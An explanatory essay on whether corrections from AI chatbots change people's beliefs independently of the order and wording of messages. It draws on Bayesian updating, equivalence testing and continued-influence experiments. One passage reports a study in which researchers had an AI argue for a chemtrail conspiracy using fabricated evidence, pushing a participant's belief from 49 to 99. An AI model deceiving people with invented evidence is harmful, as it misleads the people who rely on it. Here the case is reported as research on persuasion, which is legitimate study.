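# Whether AI fact correction can move human beliefs independently of order and framing

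## What does it mean for a correction to work independently of order and framing?

Fact correction means telling people that something they have heard, or already believe, is false. Journalists and health agencies do it, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do a good deal of it too. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well it works. On the social network X, users ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025. What people believe after such an exchange may depend only on the facts, or also on what they heard first and how the AI presented the facts.

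In an invented example, Maria and Daniel each rate the claim that an alcoholic drink before bed helps people sleep at 70 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). On Monday, Maria reads a newsletter that repeats the claim. On Tuesday, she asks a chatbot, which calls the claim a myth in its first line and then explains that alcohol disrupts sleep and wakes people in the night. Daniel asks the chatbot on Monday and gets the same facts in a gentler reply, then reads the same newsletter on Tuesday. When they rate the claim again on Wednesday, Maria gives it 50 and Daniel gives it 40.

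A *correction* is any message stating that a claim is false, whether or not it includes reasons or an account of what is true instead. The *endpoint* is the belief a person holds after all the messages, measured at a stated time. People forget corrections, so the endpoint on Wednesday may differ from the endpoint a month later. The *route* is the sequence and wording of the messages. A correction works independently of order and framing if changing the route, but not the facts, doesn't change the endpoint. Maria's and Daniel's endpoints differed by ten points, so their correction didn't meet this definition.

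This worry is fairly limited with a printed fact-check, since every reader gets the same text. An AI system may correct millions of people, each through a different conversation. If order and framing affect what people end up believing, people who consult the same system about the same claim will reach different beliefs for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Whoever sets the system's tone or decides what it mentions first would also have some influence over public belief without changing any facts. A few systems can reach many people. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites a report that eight AI bots now write half of X's Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under posts. *Asking Grok* (2026) points out that Grok replies inside public threads, so bystanders also read a correction that the AI worded for somebody else.

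### What can vary: order

The most obvious kind of order is whether the correction comes before or after the falsehood, which is the difference between Maria's case and Daniel's. Correcting a claim after people have met it is *debunking*, and correcting it beforehand is *prebunking*. A correction can also do both. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a misleading post with a "false" tag and an explanation beside it. Readers probably take in the tag before the post and the explanation after it.

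Psychologists call it *primacy* when the information that came first carries more weight, and *recency* when the information that came last does. Maria encountered the falsehood first and ended up believing it more, which looks like primacy. But her chatbot was also blunter than Daniel's, so we can't tell from her case whether order or tone made the difference.

Order also varies within a single correction. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) included the alcohol claim among their test items and corrected it in more than one order. The myth-first version, about 65 words long, stated the claim, labelled it a myth and then explained what alcohol does to sleep. The fact-first version gave the explanation before naming the myth. Advocates of myth-first want the fact to be freshest in memory, while advocates of fact-first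 want it to shape how people read the rest.

Order can also mean the order of turns in a conversation. An *AI dialogue* is a back-and-forth text exchange in which a language model responds to the person's own reasons for a belief. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) treats this as what distinguishes it from a static fact-check. The effect of order is hard to isolate here because the model bases each reply on what the person has just written, so someone who raises the same doubts in a different order may well receive different facts. If two such people end up with different beliefs, the cause could be how people weigh a sequence of messages, or that the AI told them different things.

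### What can vary: framing

*Framing* means differences in wording, tone, emphasis or stated source that leave the facts conveyed unchanged. This definition covers two rather different kinds of variation, and *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes them in the way most useful here.

An equivalency framing effect occurs when logically equivalent wordings lead people to different judgements, as with "5% unemployment" and "95% employment". In a famous demonstration, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other was a gamble. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22% did. An emphasis framing effect is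 looser, and occurs when a speaker changes people's judgements by drawing attention to one relevant consideration instead of another. For example, people tend to support more government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps the poor get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes. These are different considerations, so a person who responds differently to them is not contradicting themselves.

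On Druckman's account, a competent citizen's preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of how a question is asked. The same standard applies to beliefs about facts, though corrections seldom allow a clean test of it. For example, Swire-Thompson and colleagues mention two ways to correct the old claim that people use only 10% of their brains, which are to call the claim false or to state that people use all of their brains. Someone who believes the second message learns more than the first one contains, because the 10% claim would also be false if people used 60% of their brains.

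Most experiments on corrections vary framing in the wider sense, which includes tone and stated source. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds and presented the exchange to others as a debate, while keeping the instructions on what the AI should argue the same. It is less clear that people *ought* to be indifferent to this kind of framing. The source of a message is evidence about whether it is true, and Ecker and colleagues note that discounting a correction from a source with low credibility can be quite rational. So responding the same way to equivalent wordings is close to a minimum requirement of consistency, but a sensible person might respond differently depending on the stated source.

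Changing the order of questions can also change how they are framed. In an old survey experiment that Druckman discusses, 36% of Americans said, when asked this first, that the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Only the order differed, but the earlier question made people think about fairness, as an emphasis frame would.

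### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI corrections "work" may mean that a correction lowers false belief, that it never raises it, or that it leads to the same belief regardless of order and framing. People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. The invented numbers below show how the claims differ, and the first row is Maria and Daniel.

| Belief before | Endpoint by route A | Endpoint by route B | Lowers false belief? | Never raises it? | Same endpoint? |
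|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 40 | yes | yes | no |
| 70 | 45 | 45 | yes | yes | yes |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | no | yes | yes |
| 70 | 55 | 75 | on average | no | no |

In the first row, the correction works both times and harms nobody, but the route still accounts for ten points. In the third row, the correction changes nothing by any route, so it is useless even though it is completely independent of order and framing. Independence alone is therefore not a measure of quality, and a designer might reasonably prefer the first row to the third.

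A correction has a *backfire effect* when it leaves belief in the false claim higher than before, or higher than it would have been with no correction. A much milder and more common failure is the *continued influence effect*, in which people go on relying on a claim in later reasoning after someone has retracted it. In the standard experiment, participants read a report of, for example, a fire that arson probably caused, then a notice that arson was not the cause. When asked later what the authorities should do, many still reason as if there were an arsonist, including people who can recall the retraction.

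A large change in belief doesn't show that a correction works independently of order and framing. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was unsure whether the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. After a conversation full of fabricated evidence with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for the idea, the rating rose to 99. A second conversation, in which the AI rebutted the false claims, lowered it to 10. The correction was strikingly successful, but the participant had the conversations in only one order, so we don't know what their final rating would have been if the rebuttal had come first.

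### How the experiments work

Nobody can encounter the same correction with a fresh mind twice, so researchers compare groups. They randomly assign people to different orders or framings, which makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else. Any difference in average final beliefs beyond what chance would produce must then come from the order or framing. But this comparison only measures average effects. If half the people would end at 30 under order A and 60 under order B, and the other half would do the reverse, both groups would average 45. The experiment would show no effect of order, even though order changed each person's final belief by 30 points.

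In many studies, participants rate their belief both before and after the correction. In the AI dialogue experiments, participants describe a conspiracy theory they find credible and explain why, and the model restates it in a single sentence. This sentence is the *focal belief*, the claim that the dialogue addresses. Participants rate it from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the AI.

A drop between the two ratings does not prove that the conversation changed anyone's belief. Costello and colleagues kept only people whose first rating was 50 or more, and a group selected for high scores will tend to score somewhat lower the next time anyway, because some of them gave an unusually high rating the first time. To rule out this effect, called regression to the mean, the researchers had 203 of the participants in their second experiment talk with the AI about something irrelevant, such as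 whether cats or dogs make better companions. Regression to the mean can also make a correction look harmful. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) showed with simulated data that when a question measures belief unreliably, people who start with low ratings will often give higher ones the second time, even though the simulated correction lowered everyone's belief. They recommend measuring belief before and after the correction, and including a control group that gives both ratings but gets no correction.

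Another comparison requires people who never saw the false claim. In one experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people saw the claim alone, a fact-check alone, the claim followed by the fact-check, or neither, and were tested either immediately or a week later. Comparing the group that saw both with the claim-only group shows whether the correction helps, while comparing it with the group that saw neither shows how much of the claim's influence remains. If people who saw only the fact-check believe the claim more than people who saw neither, the fact-check has backfired.

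None of those comparisons tests whether people reach the same beliefs when the order or framing changes. That test requires at least two groups that see both the falsehood and the correction, in different orders or framings, with the facts held constant. Even then, when the falsehood comes last, the correction is older by the time of the final rating, so forgetting may explain some of the difference.

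### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Suppose researchers test Maria's order and Daniel's order with 100 people each, and the final ratings average 47 and 45. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the two-point gap is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that order makes no difference.

A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. It means only that the data would be unsurprising if the true difference were zero. If the study is small or noisy, the data might be just as unsurprising if the true difference were five points. The mistake is common. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim was based on a non-significant result.

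An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first fix a margin, the smallest difference they would care about, before seeing the data. Say it is 5 points on the 0 to 100 scale. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true difference is −5 or lower and one against the possibility that it is +5 or higher:

t_L = (M₁ − M₂ + 5) / SE  and  t_U = (M₁ − M₂ − 5) / SE

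M₁ and M₂ are the two average endpoints, and SE is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone shifts the difference between them. The researchers may call the routes equivalent only if the data reject *both* possibilities. In the invented study, SE is about 2.8, which gives t_L = 2.5 and t_U = −1.1. t_L is above the usual threshold of about 1.65, but t_U is not below −1.65, as it would need to be. The study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence, so its result is "undetermined".

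With 1,000 people in each group and the same averages, the standard error drops to about 0.9. The two-point gap becomes statistically significant, and the equivalence test also succeeds. Both results can hold because order has an effect, but one smaller than the margin, which is the smallest effect considered important. The conclusion depends heavily on that margin, which researchers have to choose by judgement because the data can't determine it.

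Some recent work on AI persuasion reports null results with confidence intervals, which let readers apply their own margin for treating two effects as equal. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues compared how much an AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory with how much it could lower it. The two effects differed by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.95 to 4.01), so the data rule out a gap of much more than 4 points in either direction. Readers can treat the effects as equal if they consider 5 points trivial, but not if they care about a difference of 3 points.

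Other researchers use Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit "some difference". In one experiment with 99 people, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues found no significant difference between myth-first and fact-first corrections, and a Bayes factor of about 2.5 in favour of no difference. On the scale they use, a factor under 3 is only anecdotal evidence. When they tested a new group one or three weeks after the corrections, myth-first corrections worked better. Yet *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), cites these experiments as evidence that corrections were "equally effective" in either order, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

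## Should a rational person's final belief depend on the order of the evidence?

Maria and Daniel ended ten points apart. Whether either of them made a mistake depends on what a perfectly rational person would have done with the same messages. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem in probability that specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. By this standard, order makes no difference as long as the evidence stays the same. But moving a correction from after a falsehood to before it, or rewording it, can change what a sensible person learns from it.

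### Why order cancels out in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.8 means odds of 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule is then:

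new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Priya has no idea whether a claim is true, so her odds are 1. She reads a report that was four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, and then another with a likelihood ratio of 3/7, which counts against the claim. Her probability rises to 0.8 after the first report and falls to about 0.63 after the second, because her final odds are 1 × 4 × 3/7 = 12/7. If she reads the reports in the opposite order, her probability drops to 0.3 before it rises, but her final odds are still 1 × 3/7 × 4 = 12/7.

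The favourable report adds 30 points on a 0 to 100 scale if she reads it first and 33 if she reads it second. Because a report's effect in points depends on when she reads it, researchers comparing how much weight people give to different evidence often use the logarithm of the odds, where a report adds or subtracts the same amount wherever the person starts.

The ratios have to allow for overlap between reports. If two newspapers reprint the same press release, Priya learns almost nothing new from the second one she reads, so its ratio is close to 1. This is true whichever paper she reads second, so the order still doesn't affect her final belief.

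Order does matter if a person averages instead of multiplying. Suppose a man starts out 50% confident, hears one friend say 80% and another say 30%, and each time moves halfway towards what he has just heard. He ends at 47.5% if the doubtful friend speaks last and at 60% if the confident friend speaks last. The belief-adjustment model, an influential psychological account of order effects, describes people as doing something like this in some tasks. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, treat this kind of result as a reason not to split the difference. They imagine a newspaper reader who is 40% confident of something, finds that a columnist is 80% confident of it, and then reads another column. They argue that the order of the columns should be irrelevant because the total information is the same. Their preferred rule multiplies the reader's odds by the columnist's, 2/3 × 4, which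 gives about 73% after the first column, while splitting the difference gives 60%.

### When evidence only shifts a probability

Priya knew exactly what each report said. Evidence is often vaguer than that, like a glimpse of a face in a crowd or half of an overheard conversation, and it makes something more or less likely without establishing any fact that a person could put into words. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for such cases, now known as *Jeffrey conditionalization*. The input is a new probability, y, for some proposition E. The person keeps their views about what would follow if E were true and if E were false, and recalculates their belief in any other claim H:

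P′(H) = P(H | E) × y + P(H | not E) × (1 − y)

Suppose E is "the neighbours have moved out". Bare windows set the probability of E at 0.8, and later a faint glow behind the door sets it at 0.3. Under Jeffrey's rule, the final probability of E is 0.3. If the glow came first, it would be 0.8. Each input overwrites the one before, which looks like the kind of recency effect that a rational rule should exclude.

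Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is a defect. Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that the input should be a measure of how strongly the experience supports E, rather than the resulting probability. Marc Lange defended Jeffrey's rule in 2000 by arguing that the two sequences contain different experiences, because an experience that lowers someone's probability from 0.5 to 0.3 is not the same as one that would lower it from 0.8 to 0.3.

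The mathematician Carl Wagner (2002) made this precise. On his account, two people learn the same thing when their odds change by the same factor, not when they arrive at the same probability. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 multiplies the odds by 3/7, or about 0.43. Going from 0.8 to 0.3 multiplies them by 3/28, or about 0.11, which takes evidence four times as strong. Treating both as the same "0.3 input" therefore changes the evidence along with the order. If the windows multiply the odds by 4 and the glow multiplies them by 3/7, the result is Priya's 0.63 in either order.

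For the order of the evidence not to matter, the effect of each piece of evidence has to be measured as a ratio of new to old odds. Jeffrey's own discussion tried to secure the same result with "relevance quotients", the new probability divided by the old, but Wagner (2021) notes in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* that it contained a subtle error. One drawback of such quotients is that they can produce probabilities above 1. A change from 0.5 to 0.8 is a quotient of 1.6, and applying that to a starting probability of 0.7 gives 1.12.

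I would be wrong to leave the matter there, because a harder problem remains.

 

Weisberg (2009), in *Commutativity or Holism?*, argued that Jeffrey's rule cannot both make order irrelevant and allow for the way the meaning of an experience depends on background assumptions. Suppose a shopper sees a jumper that looks green and raises the probability that it is green to 0.8, then learns that the shop has a green light bulb. This news ought to lower the probability. But the shopper initially had no reason to connect the bulb's colour with the jumper's, and Jeffrey's rule keeps the two unconnected after the look, so the probability stays at 0.8. If the shopper had heard about the bulb first, the look would have changed the probability very little.

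Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities. Looking at the jumper should change the probabilities of combinations, such as "green jumper, ordinary bulb" and "white jumper, green bulb", so that later news about the bulb has its proper effect. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a problem. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that the existing rules do not cover evidence whose meaning depends on a theory, and proposes a new one that does.

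A retraction, like the news about the bulb, undermines the reason for a belief that somebody already holds. On any of these views, people can respond to it properly only if they have kept track of why they hold the belief. Someone who remembers that the jumper is green, but not that it looked green in that shop, won't realise that the news about the bulb gives them a reason to doubt its colour.

### How much a retraction should undo

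After a retraction, belief should return to its starting value only if the retraction shows that the original report carried no information. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025), in *Retractions*, built an experiment in which that was true. A computer put five balls in a virtual box. One was the "truth ball", which was yellow or blue with equal probability, and the others were "noise balls", two of each colour. Participants saw the colours of balls that were drawn from the box and then put back, and estimated the probability that the truth ball was yellow. Sometimes the computer picked an earlier draw at random and revealed whether it was a noise ball.

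A yellow draw has a probability of 3/5 if the truth ball is yellow and 2/5 if it is blue, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. Two yellow draws should raise a participant's belief that the truth ball is yellow from 0.5 to about 0.69. Learning that one of them was noise should return the belief to 0.6, the right answer after a single yellow draw. A new blue draw should also return it to 0.6, because its ratio is 1/1.5. The effect of a retraction can therefore be compared with two exact benchmarks, never having seen the retracted draw and seeing a new draw of the opposite colour.

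In experiments by Gonçalves and colleagues, people's beliefs moved about 50% less on average after a retraction than after an equivalent new draw. The researchers recruited 1,212 participants across several versions of the task and paid them for accuracy, and the gap remained when the wording of the retraction changed. People also moved further when the retraction concerned the latest draw than when it concerned an earlier one, although the arithmetic is identical. Politics and distrust are unlikely to explain these errors, since the task was about coloured balls. The researchers think retractions are harder to reason about because their meaning depends on the evidence they cancel.

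The benchmark depends on the computer choosing at random which draw to check. If it instead looked for a noise ball and announced only that, the correct answer after two yellow draws and one such announcement would be 0.67 rather than 0.6. The computer passed over the other draw, which raises the probability that this draw was the truth ball from 1/5 to 1/3. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that such selective retractions can lead a perfectly Bayesian person to behave in ways that resemble continued influence, or even backfire. Fact-checkers are also selective, since they usually check claims they suspect are false. A reader who sees a fact-checker refute one argument for a claim and ignore another may reasonably find the other a little more credible.

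Outside the laboratory, people also have to decide whether to believe the retraction. Imagine someone who gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a restaurant made its customers ill. A news report raises this to 0.5. The paper then withdraws the report, and the reader is 70% confident that it was baseless. The new belief is an average over the two possibilities:

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29

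This is Jeffrey's rule again, with "the report was baseless" as the proposition whose probability has changed. The reader ends nine percentage points above where they started. An experimenter would record this as a continued influence effect, but the reader has made no mistake. If the reader were 90% confident that the report was baseless, their final belief would be 0.23, and only complete confidence would return it to 0.2.

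The calculation takes 0.5 as the right belief if the report was sound, which assumes the reader had not already allowed for the report being baseless. A reader who had put that possibility at 10% would end at 0.30. The calculation also assumes that the retraction contains no other information about the restaurant. If the paper adds that the sick customers had all eaten somewhere else, the reader's belief should fall below 0.2. Chatbot corrections usually include reasons like this, so a return to the starting belief is often too low a standard for them.

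The calculation does not depend on order. If the reader first heard that a baseless report was going round, and was just as confident that it was baseless after reading it, the answer would still be 0.29. Rational continued influence alone is therefore not a reason for order to matter.

### How far the rational account reaches

Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, argue that order matters because of the sources. If a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises belief from 0.2 to 0.5, a denial from an equally reliable and independent source has a ratio of 1/4 and cancels it exactly. But the source of a retraction normally knows about the report and may have made it. If readers think this source might well deny even a true report, the denial is weaker evidence. With a ratio of 1/2, belief would fall only to 0.33.

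To see whether people make such assumptions, the researchers gave 101 participants four short news stories. In one, a police officer blamed a road accident on the driver, and later the same officer or another source withdrew the claim. Participants estimated how reliable the sources were and how likely they were to make false statements in various circumstances. The researchers put these estimates into a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to show how each belief should affect the others. In this model, the contradiction lowered trust in the sources, but belief in the original claim stayed above its starting level, so it was correct for the claim to keep some influence, given what participants assumed.

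The participants' actual behavior is less clear. When they rated statements about the story, they showed the usual continued influence. When they gave a probability that the original claim was true, it fell further than it should have under the model, and even below the starting level. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should have kept believing the claim to some extent but didn't. The starting level is uncertain because the researchers didn't ask for it and instead worked backwards from the control group's answers. They describe the control group as reading only circumstantial information, but they model it as having read the claim.

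The journal version, *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020), adds that many individuals accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few could carry out the update the model requires. The study makes a good case that continued influence can be rational, but it is much weaker evidence that rational calculation produces it.

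Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, bear on a different part of the problem, the wording, which comes up below.

 

*Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) tested the rational account directly by varying the credibility of the original and retracting sources separately, in two experiments with 151 and 146 people. When the original source was more credible, participants kept relying on the retracted claim, by more than 0.8 standard deviations compared with people who had seen neither message. When the original source was less credible, this effect disappeared. Both results fit the rational account. But in the second experiment the effect also appeared, at more than 0.5 standard deviations, when the sources were equally credible and the messages should have cancelled out. This may still be compatible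 with the rational account, since equally credible sources cancel out only if they are independent. Hey and colleagues think it more likely that memory errors add to a partly rational process.

Other results support this. *Can you believe it?* (2021) found that the less people believed a retraction, the more they relied on the misinformation, as they should. But the misinformation still influenced participants substantially even when they rated the retraction as highly credible. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Desai and Reimers, 2022) found no evidence that explaining how a falsehood arose, as a lie or an honest error, made its retraction more effective.

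Corrected misinformation sometimes has no continued influence on belief. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, had 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans read that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe, and then that another prosecutor denied it. Belief in the bribe rose by about 8 points and then returned to around its starting level, whichever party the politician belonged to. The final ratings were also close, on average, to what a Bayesian network predicted from each person's own assumptions. However, the rise was small, and with only about 65 people in each condition, the lack of a significant difference from the starting level doesn't prove a complete return. In four other experiments, summarised by the Usher Institute (2025), Sanna and Lagnado also found that people took account of the reliability of both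 sources.

### How wording and timing can be evidence

The same reasoning applies to framing. Two sentences are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, introduced a stricter idea, *information equivalence*, which also depends on what a listener can infer from the speaker's choice between the two sentences. As they explain in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, people tend to describe things by whatever stands out to them. A speaker is more likely to mention the success rate of a generally impressive research team and the failure rate of a generally poor one, even if the figures are the same. A manager who gives more money to the team described by its success rate may therefore be responding sensibly to what that wording suggests about the team.

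An invented example shows how informative such a hint could be. Ten studies have tested a remedy, and three found a benefit. A fact-checker can write "three of the ten found a benefit" or "seven of the ten found none". Suppose fact-checkers who privately think the remedy is useless choose the "seven" version 80% of the time, and those who think it works choose it 40% of the time. Reading the "seven" version doubles the odds that this fact-checker thinks the remedy is useless. If the fact-checker knows things the reader doesn't, such as which studies were well conducted, the reader should become more doubtful of the remedy too.

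The hint can also undermine a well-meant correction. Holmes and colleagues had 597 Americans read a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Some versions said girls do as well as boys, which implies that boys set the standard, and others said the reverse. Participants then had to choose which sex is naturally better at maths. Among those who did not mention these sentences when asked what had influenced them, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, against 35% after the reverse. Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51% and 29%. Participants better at working out what a speaker implies were also more likely to choose the sex the wording favoured.

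This suggests that many people were drawing an inference, not just reacting to a pleasant or unpleasant word. The inference wasn't necessarily a good one, though. The wording is some evidence of what the writer takes for granted, but very poor evidence about mathematical ability, especially in a report whose main point is that the two groups scored the same. Sher and McKenzie also say that their argument applies best to descriptions of a single attribute, and they leave open whether it can explain choices like those in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

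Timing can also carry information. If a company denies that its product is dangerous the day before a newspaper reports that it is, readers may infer that the company knew the report was coming. The same denial a week later, after the report, looks more like a response to the newspaper's evidence. The two sequences are different events and may have different likelihood ratios, so Bayes' rule doesn't require them to produce the same belief.

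### Which differences count as mistakes

One way to tell a mistake from a reasonable inference is to suppose the person learns that a coin toss decided the order and wording. The order and wording are then no evidence of the speaker's motives or private opinions. A reader who had taken the "seven of the ten" wording as a hint should drop that inference, and any remaining difference in belief between the two wordings is an error. It is also an error to give a report more weight merely because it came last, or to count a reprinted press release twice. Keeping some belief in a claim after a doubtful source has retracted it is reasonable by this test, because the coin toss doesn't affect how reliable that source is.

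The gap between Maria's and Daniel's final beliefs is hard to justify. They read the same newsletter and got the same facts from the same chatbot, so they could not infer anything about anyone's motives from the order. Maria might have taken the blunt reply as a sign that the evidence was strong, but then her final belief should have been lower than Daniel's, and it was higher. The gap would be reasonable if the bluntness made her suspect that the chatbot was biased. Otherwise, it is probably a mistake, or one of them forgot part of what they read.

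In most experiments on corrections, researchers randomly assign which version each person sees, but the participants don't know that. They respond as they would to a speaker who chose the words for a reason. A gap in belief between two groups therefore shows that the version people saw affected their beliefs, but not that anyone reasoned badly. Researchers could learn more by telling half the participants that the wording was random and checking whether the gap closes among them.

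## Why does a retracted falsehood keep influencing people?

Someone who doubts a retraction has a good reason to keep some belief in the original claim. But people also keep using a claim when they have read the retraction and can repeat it. Much of what psychologists know about this comes from studies that use a made-up story about a fire.

### The warehouse fire

The best-known version of the experiment is in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994). Students read a booklet of short messages, one per page, about a fire at a stationery warehouse. A fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire. A police investigator then passes on reports that the closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which the paint and gas would explain. Near the end, the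 investigator says that the closet was empty before the fire.

A control group of students reads the same story without any mention of paint or gas. In their version, the investigator says from the start that the closet was empty, and a message about two firefighters leaving hospital replaces the correction.

Afterwards, everyone writes down what they remember, spends ten minutes on an unrelated task and fills in a questionnaire. Some questions test memory for facts, and others ask for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The researchers count the answers that fit the idea that someone carelessly kept paint and gas in the closet.

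*Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) reports an earlier experiment of this kind with 64 students. Those who read the correction several messages after the falsehood gave an average of 3.5 such answers to the ten inference questions, compared with 1.3 in the control group. They all reported the correction accurately when tested, so they hadn't missed it.

The experiment compares people who were told a falsehood and then corrected with people who were never told it. Both groups end up with the same fact, that the closet was empty, so if the correction completely cancelled the falsehood, they would give the same answers on average. The experiment doesn't test the effect of order, because only one group was told the falsehood.

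A third group of students in the 1992 experiment read the correction immediately after the falsehood, before any mention of smoke or explosions. If the difficulty lay in tracing and undoing conclusions they had already drawn, an immediate correction should have helped. But these students gave an average of 4.0 answers based on paint and gas, which was not significantly different from the 3.5 in the group corrected later. Half of the corrected students read a blunter version, which said outright that there were no cans of paint or gas cylinders in the closet, and this had no significant effect on their inferences either. With only about 21 students in each group, however, the experiment could not have shown that timing or wording makes no difference.

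The basic result has been replicated, but the effect looks smaller than it first did. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six inference questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the paint and gas. Dividing the points evenly would give those answers 15 points in total. The control group gave them 15.8 and the corrected group 21.7. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.29), less than half of the 1.52 in the original study.

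Desai and Reimers found no difference between the corrected and control groups in two earlier online experiments, reported in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (2019). But Laurent and colleagues point out that the control group also read about the paint and gas, in a message saying that the closet reportedly containing them had been empty. The correction may have worked completely, or mentioning the paint and gas in a denial may have been enough to put them in people's minds.

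### A hole in the story

Johnson and Seifert propose that readers build a mental model, a connected picture of what happened and why. In the fire story, the paint and gas explain the explosions and fumes. The retraction removes this cause without supplying another, which leaves them unexplained. Readers go back to the discredited cause because it is the only one they have.

If this is right, a detail that explains nothing should have little influence, even when people remember it well. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested this with 61 students. One group read that the closet was empty but that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Although 80% of them remembered what the shop sold, they averaged only 1.13 answers involving paint and gas. Students who first read that the closet held paint and gas, and then that it was empty,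 averaged 3.40. A group that never saw a correction averaged 3.88, which was not significantly more.

The explanation also implies that a correction should work better if it supplies a different cause. In a second experiment with 81 students, one group learned both that the closet was empty and that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which pointed to arson. The averages were:

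| What the students read | Answers based on paint and gas | Answers based on arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Only signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

Retracting the claim about paint and gas without offering another explanation made almost no difference to what students inferred. When students were given arson as an alternative explanation for the fire, their inferences came close to those of students who had never heard of the paint and gas. But these students still mentioned the paint or gas directly about three times each, as often as students who had seen no correction.

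An alternative explanation also contains more information than a bare denial. Petrol-soaked rags are evidence of arson, and if arson explains the fire, there is less reason to suspect anything in the closet. The advantage of giving an alternative is therefore not a framing effect. However, a correction can include one only when somebody knows what really happened.

### Forgetting the correction, or never working it in

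Another explanation is that people remember both the falsehood and the correction, but the falsehood comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. According to *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (2022), most earlier research focused on such failures to recall the correction. If these failures are the cause, a falsehood should have more influence the more familiar it is, and little or none on people who have the correction in mind.

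The second of these predictions fits the evidence poorly. When Johnson and Seifert left out the few students in the 1992 experiment who didn't recall the correction, the results were the same. Desai and Reimers, in their study of whether it helps to explain how a falsehood arose, counted the people who relied on the falsehood at least once but acknowledged that it had been corrected. With a plain correction, 65% of those who read the fire story did this, compared with 22% of those who read a story about a van crash. Forgetting can't explain why these people relied on the falsehood, unless they recalled the correction only when asked about it. The gap between the two stories is also a reason not to generalise from the fire story alone.

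A third possibility is that people understand the correction but never fully update their understanding of the event. This overlaps with the causal gap explanation, since readers may keep their old account because they have nothing to replace the false part, but it also covers readers who don't make the effort. If the failure happens during reading, information that would help people judge the falsehood or the correction should matter only if they have it by then. If the failure happens when they recall the event, the same information should still help later.

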